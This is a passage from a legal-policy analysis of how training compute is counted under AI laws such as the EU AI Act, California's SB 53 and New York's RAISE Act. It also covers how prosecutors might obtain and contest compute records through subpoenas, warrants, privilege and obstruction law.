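The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and its recitals mention pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a provider should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The provider may estimate the total from chip usage, the model's architecture or any other method, provided that in its best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

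The Commission's guidelines also contain a narrower measure for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The indicative threshold is 10^23 floating-point operations, and a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The same model can therefore have two correct training totals under the guidelines.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting everything a developer spends on a project. They allow two main exemptions, one for open resources that the developer obtained free from others and one for work that only reduces risks to society. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that others could audit.

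| Computation | SB 53 | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless it only reduces societal risk |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, but training separate reward models need not | Counts, with the same exemption |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, unless the data is publicly accessible | Counts |
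| Training a teacher model | Not mentioned | Need not count | Counts |
| Abandoned runs | Not mentioned | Need not count if they only taught the staff something | Counts |
| Merged models | Not mentioned | Training of the combined models counts | Counts for the developer's own models |
| Evaluation | Not mentioned | Need not count if purely diagnostic | Counts, unless it only tests for societal risk |
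| Another firm's earlier training | Unclear | Counts if the developer builds on the parameters | Exempt if free and open |
| Low-precision operations | No separate rule | Count like any others | No recommendation |

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Nobody disputes that pre-training counts. Whether to count fine-tuning is harder to decide, because most of it changes a model only slightly, and a rule that counted every small adjustment would force developers to keep a running total for years. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore recommend counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute. They cite evidence that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it reaches 14.4 per cent of that compute.

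In the example, reinforcement learning used 29 per cent as much compute as pre-training, so it would count. But if a laboratory used 9.0 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 1.3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, the fine-tuning would be only 14 per cent of the pre-training and would not count, leaving the legal total at 9.0 × 10^25. Slightly more fine-tuning would pass the cut-off, so all of it would count and the total would jump to more than 1.03 × 10^26. That may be tolerable in a reporting rule, but in a criminal one a defendant's liberty could depend on whether a batch of work belonged to pre-training or to fine-tuning.

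Reinforcement learning raises a separate question about which computation counts. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring system marks the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to favour the successful ones. Much of the arithmetic goes into producing the attempts. SB 53 refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers both the attempts and the adjustments, whereas a count limited to parameter updates might leave out the attempts. The scoring system may itself be a trained model, and the European Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train it. Applying either rule therefore requires a breakdown of the laboratory's 2.0 × 10^25.

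### Synthetic data and teacher models

The argument for counting the compute used to generate synthetic data is that the model learns from that data. A developer that uses a lot of compute to generate high-quality data may need less for the training itself, so a law that counted only the training itself would encourage developers to shift compute into data generation. The European Commission also requires providers to count the compute used to generate data they discard. If a laboratory generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten.

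*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, urged the drafters of the EU's code of practice to remove this kind of tracking. It argued that a developer rarely uses a whole synthetic dataset in the final mixture and cannot technically isolate the compute behind the portions it does use. Counting all the samples answers the first point, since the developer no longer has to trace which ones it used. It doesn't settle how to treat a dataset used for several models. If the laboratory in the example had also trained a second model on its synthetic data, it could argue that only half of the 1.5 × 10^25 belonged to the first model, whose total would then be 0.975 × 10^26, below the threshold.

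The Commission's exception for publicly accessible data also lets a developer claim a lower total. The Commission made the exception because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other material on the web, but the text doesn't exclude data that the developer itself published. If the laboratory put its synthetic data online, it could claim a total of 0.90 × 10^26 for the same model.

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Commission lets the provider leave out the compute that went into training the teacher, although generating private training data with it should still count under the rule on synthetic data. Casper and colleagues would include the teacher. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of under $6 million without including the model from which it had distilled some of V3's abilities. (DeepSeek's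 report did state that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.)

If the laboratory had generated its synthetic data with an older model of its own, trained with 9.0 × 10^25 operations, the broadest total would rise from 1.15 × 10^26 to 2.05 × 10^26. But the laboratory probably built the older model to sell. If it later distilled five students from that model, this rule would count all 9.0 × 10^25 operations toward each student.

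The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, tried to avoid the addition altogether. It treated a model as a frontier model if the developer had distilled it from one and spent more than $5 million on the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would instead adjust the student's total for the compute that the teacher saved, by a factor of up to about ten, so a student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could count as 2 × 10^26. They suggest similar adjustments for models that a developer enlarges instead of training from scratch, and for models that use more compute when answering questions. But they acknowledge that their savings estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure savings. A regulator could use such adjustments to choose models for closer inspection, but a prosecutor could not use them unless the statute provided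 for them, because they count operations that the developer never performed.

### Abandoned runs, evaluation and merged models

If a laboratory discards the parameters from a failed run, the final model contains none of them, though the engineers may have learned from the run. The European Commission leaves out compute that helps only "through lessons learnt by humans". Casper and colleagues would count discarded branches, since developers often train several versions and release the best. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for excluding these branches in its 2024 guidance. The Commission's position seems inconsistent with its treatment of synthetic data. It counts the compute used to generate the 90 samples that the laboratory rejected, but apparently not the compute used to train nine rejected models if the tenth was better.

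Repeated computation raises a similar question on a smaller scale. When a machine fails, engineers restart from the last saved copy of the parameters and lose the work done since. Chips also recalculate intermediate results they lacked the memory to store. The Commission exempts these recalculations but doesn't mention lost work, although under its general rule, work that didn't affect the model shouldn't count. Casper and colleagues would count the operations the hardware performed, including multiplications by zero. If the laboratory resumed an abandoned run or reused its parameters as a starting point, the exemption for human lessons would no longer apply.

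Casper and colleagues count the computation used for tests that help engineers decide which version of a model to keep and what to train next, even though the tests themselves don't change the model. They exempt tests for national-security dangers, because developers might otherwise run fewer of them.

Developers can also merge models by averaging their parameters. The Commission includes the compute used to train all the merged models, which can lead to double counting. Suppose a laboratory makes two copies of a model pre-trained with 7.0 × 10^25 operations, fine-tunes each with another 1.0 × 10^25, and merges them. Adding the total compute behind each copy gives 1.6 × 10^26 operations, but the chips performed only 9.0 × 10^25. The lower figure is surely right, since the laboratory ran the pre-training only once.

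### Another firm's work

A start-up might download a free model that another company trained with 8.0 × 10^25 operations, then train it further with 3.0 × 10^25 of its own. The model's training has now used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, but the start-up performed little more than a quarter of them.

SB 53 can be read either way. Its rule for counting compute includes the original run as well as later changes, so the result may be a frontier model. But its definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, and the start-up can argue that it used only 3.0 × 10^25. The European Commission counts the earlier training towards the model's total, but normally treats a firm that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The start-up used 37.5 per cent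 of the original compute, so it would qualify as the provider, but it would not if it had used 2.5 × 10^25. A firm that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

Casper and colleagues would disregard the 8.0 × 10^25 operations, partly because outsiders often cannot establish how much compute went into an open model. They would still count them if the same developer, or a formal partner, had released the model within about six months before the new project began. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished model and restart the count from zero. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million, to fine-tune a model that was already covered. Under that rule, the prosecutor would not have to prove how much the second firm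 knew about the first firm's logs, but she would still have to prove that the starting model was covered.

### Number formats

Chips work faster at lower precision, meaning with fewer digits per number. A training run in an 8-bit format needs roughly as many operations as the same run in 16 bits but finishes sooner. The European Commission tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. American statutes that refer to "integer or floating-point operations" appear to mean the same. Federal regulators can weight by precision, as they do in the export rules for AI chips, which multiply a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles.

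The word "integer" causes a different problem. Computers use whole-number arithmetic to keep track of where data sits in memory as well as for calculations inside the model, and a statute read literally might count both. Engineers normally leave the memory tracking out of their totals, and a prosecutor who needed it to reach the threshold would have a weak case.

### Broad and narrow counting

Counting more kinds of computation makes a threshold harder to evade. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) observe that developers now make models more capable with synthetic data and with methods that are hard to classify as either training or use. They recommend including by default all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates in the released model, with exclusions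 based on clear criteria. They also warn that any definition gives developers a reason to design around it.

The total is easier to prove when the law counts compute narrowly. A pre-training run has a start, an end and usually one set of logs. Research experiments, shared datasets and older teacher models belong to different teams, and someone has to divide their compute between products. Including each of these raises the total, but it also adds a record that may be missing and an allocation that the defence can attack. A broad definition can therefore cover more developers without making any of them easier to convict.

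Often the choice of which computation to count won't matter. In the example, the broadest total is about 1.64 times the pre-training figure. For laboratories with the same proportions, a pre-training run above 10^26 crosses the threshold on every reading and one below about 6.1 × 10^25 does not cross it on any, so the law has to settle only the cases in between.

### How a criminal court resolves the doubt

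Judges decide what a statute means, starting with its words, structure and purpose. Under wording like SB 53's, the government would argue that generating synthetic training data counts because a developer "uses" the compute that produces its training material, and because the word "include" introduces examples rather than a complete list. The defence would answer that the listed activities all change the model itself, while synthetic data is generated by a model that already exists. Both readings are reasonable. Abandoned runs are an easier question, because saying that a developer trained this model using computation that was never applied to it would stretch the ordinary meaning of "trained".

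If doubt remains, the defence can invoke the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. American judges disagree about how much doubt the rule requires. In *Wooden v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a man who burgled ten storage units in one night did so on one "occasion", not ten. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that lenity should apply whenever reasonable doubt about a statute's meaning survives the ordinary tools of interpretation. Justice Kavanaugh replied that the rule requires a "grievous" ambiguity and should rarely decide a case. California's courts apply it only when two reasonable readings are about equally strong.

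The closest recent decision, *Bittner v. United States* (2023), was also about counting. Alexandru Bittner filed five annual reports of his foreign bank accounts late, and the law allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The government counted 272 accounts and demanded $2.72 million, but the Supreme Court counted five reports, which reduced the penalty to $50,000. The majority relied mainly on the statute's text, and noted that the government's earlier guidance had pointed towards the lower count. Only Justice Jackson joined the part of Justice Gorsuch's opinion that relied on the rule of lenity. A developer could argue from *Bittner* that the narrower count fits the text better, and could search the government's old guidance for support for that count.

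On these authorities, the laboratory in the example would probably win if its statute didn't mention synthetic data. If it won, its total would be 0.90 × 10^26.

The defence might also ask the court to strike the law down as too vague. Due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and to limit arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015) and *United States v. Davis* (2019), the Supreme Court struck down clauses that made judges imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime and estimate its risk. A compute threshold is much more definite. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court explained that difficulty in proving a fact doesn't make a law vague, but "the indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is" does. The defence therefore couldn't base a vagueness challenge on missing logs, but it might have grounds for one if the law doesn't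 define which computation counts toward the total.

Even then, courts prefer narrowing a law to striking it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), a prosecution of Enron's former chief executive, the Supreme Court limited a loosely worded fraud statute to bribes and kickbacks, its undisputed core. A judge could similarly limit "trained" to the activities that plainly qualify. The laboratory in the example would then be acquitted, but the law would still apply to a developer whose pre-training alone took 3 × 10^26 operations.

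Fair notice also limits how far a court can reinterpret a statute after the fact. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), two Black students had stayed in a drugstore restaurant after staff told them to leave. The statute prohibited entering premises after a warning, but the state's highest court extended it to cover staying after one. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the students couldn't have foreseen that reading. Likewise, a court shouldn't convict a developer by deciding after a training run that the computation used to generate synthetic data counts, if the developer had no reason to expect that.

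Published guidance would give notice, but it couldn't make conduct criminal if the statute didn't. The Supreme Court said in *Abramski v. United States* (2014) that courts, not the government, interpret criminal laws, and in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) it ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A binding regulation would carry more weight than guidance if Congress had given the agency power to define the total.

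European human rights law holds businesses to a higher standard. *Cantoni v. France* (1996) concerned a supermarket manager convicted of selling products such as vitamin C that French law reserved for pharmacists. The definition of a medicine was unclear in borderline cases, but the European Court of Human Rights found that the conviction did not violate his rights, because a professional could have taken legal advice about the risk. An AI company with lawyers and access to the Commission's guidelines would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a conviction.

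### What the expert should report

An expert witness should leave the interpretation of the threshold to the judge. In *Marx & Co. v. Diners' Club* (1977), the federal appeals court in New York held that a trial judge should not have let a lawyer testify about the parties' legal obligations under a contract. An engineer who tells the jury that "training compute was 1.05 × 10^26" does something similar without meaning to, because that figure is correct only if the computation used to generate synthetic data counts.

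She should give a separate figure for each activity and a total for each plausible reading, and label each total with what it includes, such as "pre-training and reinforcement learning". She also has to state how she divided shared work and check that she hasn't counted anything twice. Laboratories sometimes save the attempts from reinforcement learning and reuse them as synthetic data, so the same operations can appear in two sets of records.

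The prosecutor needs these totals before she brings charges, because they show whether her case depends on a disputed reading. The judge can then rule on the reading before trial and tell the jurors which activities to add up. If the jurors also record a finding for each activity, an appeals court that disagrees with the judge can see whether the conviction still stands. In the example, excluding synthetic data and abandoned runs reduces the laboratory's total to 0.90 × 10^26 operations, and the conviction fails. If its pre-training had used 9.0 × 10^25 operations, the total without those items would be 1.10 × 10^26, and the conviction could stand.

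## Obtaining the records

A developer may have lawfully deleted its training logs before a prosecutor asks for them. Suppose a laboratory calculates that a training run used 9 × 10^25 operations, concludes that a law with a threshold of 10^26 does not apply, and files nothing. Its monitoring software overwrites the chip readings after 30 days, and a year later an engineer deletes the remaining logs to free up storage. If the run actually used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the laboratory had legal duties, but the prosecutor would need the deleted logs to show that it did.

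American law does not generally require companies to keep engineering records, so the laboratory would have had to keep its logs only if a specific law required it. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), which concerned the accounting firm that shredded its Enron files, the Supreme Court noted that businesses commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. A manager who tells staff to follow a valid policy ordinarily does nothing wrong.

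### Who must write the number down

Even a developer that admits it is over the threshold rarely has to record by how much. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model, with details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Neither list includes the number of operations. The only records the law requires a developer to keep are passages it redacts from published documents, which it must keep for five years. It would have to keep a compute figure only if it had chosen to include the figure in a document and then redacted it.

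The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same reporting list and five-year rule. It also requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to file a statement naming their owners, offices and contacts. The state's new AI office can require more information in the statement, so it could add a question about compute. But a developer that believes it is under the threshold will not file the statement.

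From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to all the materials it reasonably needs. Developers must keep the audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years. An auditor who suspected that a developer had left a model off its list might ask for that model's total training compute. However, the Act lets the developer stop auditors from taking notes or removing copies, so their files may contain a conclusion but not the logs that support it.

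The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, would require "very large" developers and their licensed assessors to keep each assessment and its supporting materials for at least five years. Very large developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Attorney General could see the assessments and materials unredacted. Since the assessments concern risk management, the materials would include compute logs only if the assessor had relied on them. The bill would also bar states from enforcing most of their own disclosure and audit rules for AI developers.

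The EU AI Act comes closest to closing the gap. Providers of general-purpose models must document the training time and the computational resources used for training, for example the number of floating-point operations, and give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The duty does not depend on the threshold for systemic risk, so a provider that says its model took 9 × 10^24 operations must still document that figure. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. An open-source developer that says it is below 10^25 therefore owes no such documentation, and a regulator who doubts the claim has the same problem as a Californian one.

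This European duty could help an American prosecutor, because a Californian company that offers its model in Europe must have the documentation, and the prosecutor can subpoena the company's copy. She would have to interpret the compute figure carefully, because the Commission's rules count the compute used to generate private synthetic data and accept estimates within 30 per cent. A European total of 1.1 × 10^26 might therefore be less than 10^26 under an American statute.

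### The reporting rule proposed in 2024

The federal government once planned to collect the figure directly. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to the law firm Akin's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), companies would have reported every quarter on models above 10^26 operations, including their plans for the next six months. They would also have reported any cluster of fast-networked chips capable of at least 10^20 operations per second.

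The cluster-reporting requirement was more useful for proof because it applied regardless of what the owner had trained. A cluster at the minimum reportable speed, running at 40 per cent utilisation, performs 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The government would have known who owned such clusters even if the owners denied crossing the training threshold. However, a developer with a cluster half that size could have crossed it in two months without having to report the hardware.

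BIS's proposed reporting requirements rested mainly on Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). No final rule is known to have been issued since the order was revoked.

### The records that exist anyway

Engineers keep detailed records for their own use, mainly because large training runs break down. Meta's technical report on Llama 3 counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pre-training. Staff can't restart a run, or find the faulty machine, without knowing which chips were doing what. Accountants, investors and suppliers also create records, some of which survive after the engineers have deleted theirs.

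| Record | What it can prove | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | Which chips a run occupied, for how long, and who started it | Do not show how hard the chips worked |
| Chip telemetry (automatic readings of activity, power and temperature) | How busy the chips were | Software often overwrites it within weeks |
| Experiment trackers | The model's size, the data processed and the run's progress | Researchers can delete or mislabel runs |
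| Checkpoints (saved copies of the model during training) | The number of parameters and often the training step reached | Reveal little about the generation of training data |
| Cloud invoices | The chip-hours the developer paid for | Often mix training with other work |
| Chip purchase and delivery records | The most computing the developer could have done | Do not show what it actually did |
| Budgets and run plans | What the developer intended, and who approved it | Plans change |
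| Messages | What people knew, and which run became which product | Figures may be rounded or mistaken |
| Investor and tax filings | Spending and total capacity | Usually cover the whole company |

No single record is likely to prove that a developer crossed the threshold. A job-scheduler log might show that a run called "heron-7" held 24,000 chips for 80 days. An investigator would still need to establish how fast those chips ran, perhaps from telemetry, and that heron-7 was the model the company later sold under another name, perhaps from a message or a witness.

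Telemetry can also mislead. The standard utilisation reading on Nvidia's chips gives the share of time during which at least one program was running on the chip, so it can show 100 per cent while the chip performs a small fraction of its peak operations. Estimating training compute from utilisation requires that fraction. Measuring it takes more detailed counters, which a laboratory may not have switched on. A prosecutor who asks only for "utilisation data" may receive the standard reading instead.

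The federal research tax credit covers the cost of renting computers for qualifying research, and a company that claims it must keep records that support the claim. A laboratory that claimed the credit for rented chips would therefore need some evidence of what it did with them, even if it had honestly believed that its model was far below 10^26. The credit does not cover the cost of chips that a company owns. In a case unrelated to tax, the prosecutor generally needs a judge's order to get the return from the Internal Revenue Service, but she can subpoena the company's supporting papers.

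### Preservation, and third parties first

The prosecutor should first prevent the records from being deleted. Under section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law on data held by service providers, she can require a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days without a judge's approval, and can renew the request for another 90. The request binds a cloud company that rents out storage or processing, but it does not cover records created later or require a laboratory to preserve its own logs.

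She can write to the laboratory anyway. Her letter would make it hard for managers to claim later that they deleted the logs without knowing about an investigation, but it would also warn a dishonest manager. So she would normally write to the cloud provider first, and to the laboratory only when she was ready to follow up at once with a subpoena or a search. The provider might still tell the laboratory. A judge can order a provider to keep quiet about a subpoena, court order or warrant, but the statute doesn't extend that power to preservation requests.

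Starting with outsiders has other advantages. A cloud provider has less motive to alter an invoice than the customer under investigation, and the prosecutor can compare its figures with whatever the laboratory later produces. The laboratory also has little ground to object. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no constitutional privacy interest in the bank's records of his account. The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) for extended records of a phone's location because they reveal so much about a person's private life, which invoices for chip-hours do not.

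Some outside suppliers are not fully independent of the developers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. Developers that own their data centres may have no cloud provider. For Google, which trains models on chips of its own design, outside evidence might come from chip manufacturers, builders and electricity suppliers. Their records would show Google's total computing capacity, but not how much of it went to each model.

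### Grand jury subpoenas

A federal grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges, and prosecutors issue subpoenas in its name. These subpoenas are the best way to avoid the circular difficulty. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991) that a grand jury may investigate merely because it suspects a crime, or even because it wants assurance that nobody has committed one. A recipient who objects that a request is irrelevant must show there is no reasonable possibility that it will produce relevant information. The prosecutor therefore doesn't have to show that a developer is over the threshold before demanding the records that would settle the question.

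The prosecutor should ask for categories of record rather than "all documents about compute", because a judge can reject a demand that is unreasonable or oppressive. In the subpoena, she might name the model, the months of training and the types of log, and request the table that links internal code names to released products. She should also request the retention settings of each logging system, so that she can tell whether a missing record was deleted or never existed.

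Subpoenas work poorly when the recipient is dishonest, because the laboratory conducts its own search. A subpoena for documents does not require the laboratory to create a calculation it never made, and it may produce millions of log lines that only its own engineers can interpret. If it refuses to comply, a judge can impose daily fines for contempt, though the litigation may take months.

Grand juries can investigate only crimes. A state attorney general investigating a breach of SB 53 therefore has to use civil powers, and federal prosecutors can't use a grand jury to gather evidence for a civil penalty. This limit matters more here than in drug or fraud cases because most compute laws carry only civil penalties.

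### Search warrants

A search gives the laboratory little time to delete records. Agents can copy server logs along with metadata showing when each file was created or changed. They first need a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause, which the Supreme Court described in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime.

An outside estimate of training compute that is too uncertain to convict anyone could still help support a warrant, together with an invoice for the chips and a message that mentions passing the threshold. A guess alone would not be enough, and if a judge later finds that the warrant lacked any reasonable basis, the defence can have the evidence excluded.

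The warrant must describe what the agents may take. A cluster may produce more log data than agents can read on the premises, so the rules allow them to copy storage and search it later. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which is easy enough to copy. But the copy would be one of the company's most valuable secrets, and foreign intelligence services would want it. Often the prosecutor needs only the number of parameters, the training step and the date, which an expert can read from the file on site.

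### Files and messages held by cloud providers

Many laboratories keep their messages and much of their data on another company's servers. The Stored Communications Act sets different requirements depending on what the prosecutor wants from that company. A subpoena is enough for basic account details, including length of service and means of payment. More detailed records of use, such as how many chips the customer ran each day, require a court order based on specific facts showing that the material is relevant to an investigation. In practice, the prosecutor needs a warrant for the contents of emails and stored files, following *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which the federal appeals court for several midwestern states held that people have a constitutional privacy interest in their email.

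Whether a log is a record about a customer or the customer's content can depend on who wrote it. The provider's own meter readings are records about the customer. If the laboratory ran its own job scheduler on rented machines and saved the log there, that log is the customer's content, and the provider may be unable to read it because the laboratory holds the encryption key. Justice Department guidance from 2017 advises prosecutors to ask a business directly for data stored with a cloud provider, unless doing so would compromise the investigation. Fear of deletion is a good reason to go to the provider first, but the prosecutor should be ready to explain it.

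Companies usually keep messages for less time than invoices. In a lawsuit brought by the game company Epic, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve internal chats, some of which were deleted by default after 24 hours.

### Insiders

One of the developer's engineers can quickly explain things that agents might not work out from the logs in a year, such as which abandoned run supplied the starting parameters for the final model, which team generated the synthetic data, and whether somebody told her to stop adding up the total compute. Without such a witness, it may be impossible to connect a code name in a log with the model named in the charge.

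SB 53's whistleblower protection has two gaps. It covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents, which may leave out the person who schedules jobs on the cluster. It also forbids only a "frontier developer" to retaliate, so an engineer dismissed for reporting that her laboratory had secretly crossed 10^26 operations would have to prove in her lawsuit that it had crossed the threshold or had begun a run meant to cross it. California's general whistleblower statute is the safer basis for her claim, because it protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a breach of law. A federal trade-secrets statute also protects people who disclose secrets in confidence to an official to report a suspected offence.

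The Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, restrains only the government, so an insider who copies files on her own initiative does not violate it. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court allowed the government to use papers that private individuals had taken from a man's office. If an agent asks the insider to go back for more, she may become the government's instrument, and the defence can then argue that the agent needed a warrant.

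Some of the best witnesses will have taken part in the offence and may refuse to testify because the answers could incriminate them. With senior Justice Department approval, the prosecutor can obtain a court order that compels testimony and bars the government from using it, or anything derived from it, against the witness. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), if the government later prosecutes that witness, it must prove that its evidence came from independent sources. The prosecutor therefore has more reason to seek immunity for the engineer who carried out the orders than for the executive who gave them. The defence will tell the jury that the witness testified to save herself, so the prosecutor needs records that match her account.

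### Evidence abroad

A company that provides cloud or communications services in the United States must produce data under its control even if the servers are in another country. Congress added this rule in the CLOUD Act of 2018, after Microsoft resisted a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. For other records held abroad, the prosecutor can ask the foreign government for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty. This often takes many months, and the foreign government may decline if the conduct is not a crime there. Few countries, if any, make it a crime to train a model with more than a given amount of compute.

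Subpoenas can reach some foreign companies. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records about payments linked to North Korea. The banks argued that Chinese law forbade them to comply, but their branches or accounts in the United States gave the court some leverage. A Shanghai laboratory with no American business would have little to lose by ignoring a subpoena. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, so even a willing laboratory might be unable to help.

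### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment protects people from being compelled to testify against themselves in a criminal case, but the Supreme Court decided in 1906 that companies can't rely on it. An AI laboratory must therefore hand over its logs, however damaging they are. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court extended this rule to the person who holds a company's records. Randy Braswell, who ran two companies and was their sole shareholder, argued that handing over their papers would amount to testifying against himself. The Court ordered him to comply, by five votes to four, but added that prosecutors could tell a jury only that the companies had delivered the documents, not that Braswell personally had.

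The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination matters more for an engineer's private notebook or a founder's personal phone. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Court held that the contents of papers people made voluntarily are not compelled testimony, but that the act of producing them can be. A person who hands over a document in effect confirms that it exists, that he has it and that it is what the subpoena describes. If the government already knows all this, the act adds nothing and the privilege does not apply.

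*United States v. Hubbell* (2000) shows the risk of a broad subpoena. Prosecutors subpoenaed eleven categories of document from Webster Hubbell, who produced 13,120 pages under an order granting him immunity for the act of production. They then charged him with tax and fraud offences discovered in those pages. The Supreme Court held that the indictment had to be dismissed because the government could not show that it had known of the documents before he produced them. A subpoena to a founder for "any notes about training compute" risks the same result. If an insider has described a particular notebook and said where the founder keeps it, the prosecutor can identify it precisely in the subpoena, or get a warrant, which doesn't require the founder to produce anything.

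The federal appeals court in New York lets former employees invoke the privilege against self-incrimination when asked to produce company documents they kept, while other appeals courts do not. AI researchers change employers often, so where the prosecutor brings the case could affect which records she obtains.

The government can also invoke the required-records doctrine against an individual. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a New York fruit wholesaler could not withhold sales records that wartime price regulations had required him to keep. The Court later set three conditions in *Grosso v. United States* (1968): the government's purpose must be essentially regulatory, the records must be of a kind the person customarily keeps, and they must have acquired "public aspects" that make them resemble public documents. Grosso, a gambler charged with evading a tax on bets, won because the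 tax was aimed at people the law already treated as suspected criminals.

A law requiring AI developers to log their compute would probably satisfy all three conditions, since training models is lawful and engineers log runs anyway. But the doctrine covers only records that the law requires, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no general duty to record compute. If a future law imposed that duty only on developers over the threshold, the government would have to show that a developer was over it before using the doctrine to get the records that would prove it. A founder who says the model was below the threshold is therefore in the strongest position to withhold his private notes.

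European law protects companies more than American law does, though not for documents. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents from a company in a competition inquiry, but may not force it to give answers that admit the infringement. The company would have to hand over the log. It is less certain that the company would have to answer "did your model exceed 10^25 operations?", because the answer might supply the fact that the Commission has to prove.

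### Compute analyses made for lawyers

The most useful document for prosecutors may be a memo in which the laboratory's lawyers ask whether it has crossed the threshold and its engineers answer with a table. Attorney-client privilege probably protects that memo. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege covers what employees tell company lawyers to get legal advice for the company. By analogy with the accountant in *United States v. Kovel* (1961), it can also cover communications with a consultant whom the lawyers hire to help them understand technical material.

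The prosecutor can still obtain the facts behind the memo. She can subpoena the logs that the engineers used and ask them in the grand jury how many chips ran and for how long, though not what they told the lawyers. Emailing a log to the legal department doesn't make it privileged. The privilege also doesn't cover a routine spreadsheet that the engineers would have made anyway to plan the next run. Documents made for both legal and business purposes are harder to classify. In a 2014 case about the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the privilege applies if obtaining legal advice was one of the significant purposes, which gives a developer some reason to have lawyers commission all its compute accounting.

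Lawyer-client privilege does not protect communications made to further a crime, such as a request for help in dividing one run's records between two subsidiaries to hide its size. The developer may also waive the privilege. If an executive's defence is that he honestly believed total compute was 9 × 10^25 operations because the lawyers' analysis said so, the court will usually let the prosecutor see that analysis. If the offence requires knowledge, a defendant near the threshold might have to choose between keeping the analysis secret and using it to explain what he believed.

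### Destroyed and falsified records

Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, a person who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record, intending to obstruct a federal investigation or other matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, faces up to 20 years in prison. The investigation need not have begun, because the statute also covers acts done "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter. The Supreme Court narrowed the statute's phrase "tangible object" in *Yates v. United States* (2015), but that ruling doesn't affect training logs, because they are records.

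An obstruction charge partly avoids the circular difficulty. To convict a manager who wiped the job-scheduler logs, the prosecutor must prove that he meant to obstruct a federal matter, but not that the run exceeded 10^26 operations. The maximum sentence is twice what the FRONTIER Act proposes for defying an emergency order, so he could face a longer sentence for destroying the logs than for the offence they would have proved. Lying to federal agents about the number of operations is a separate crime, with a maximum of five years in most cases.

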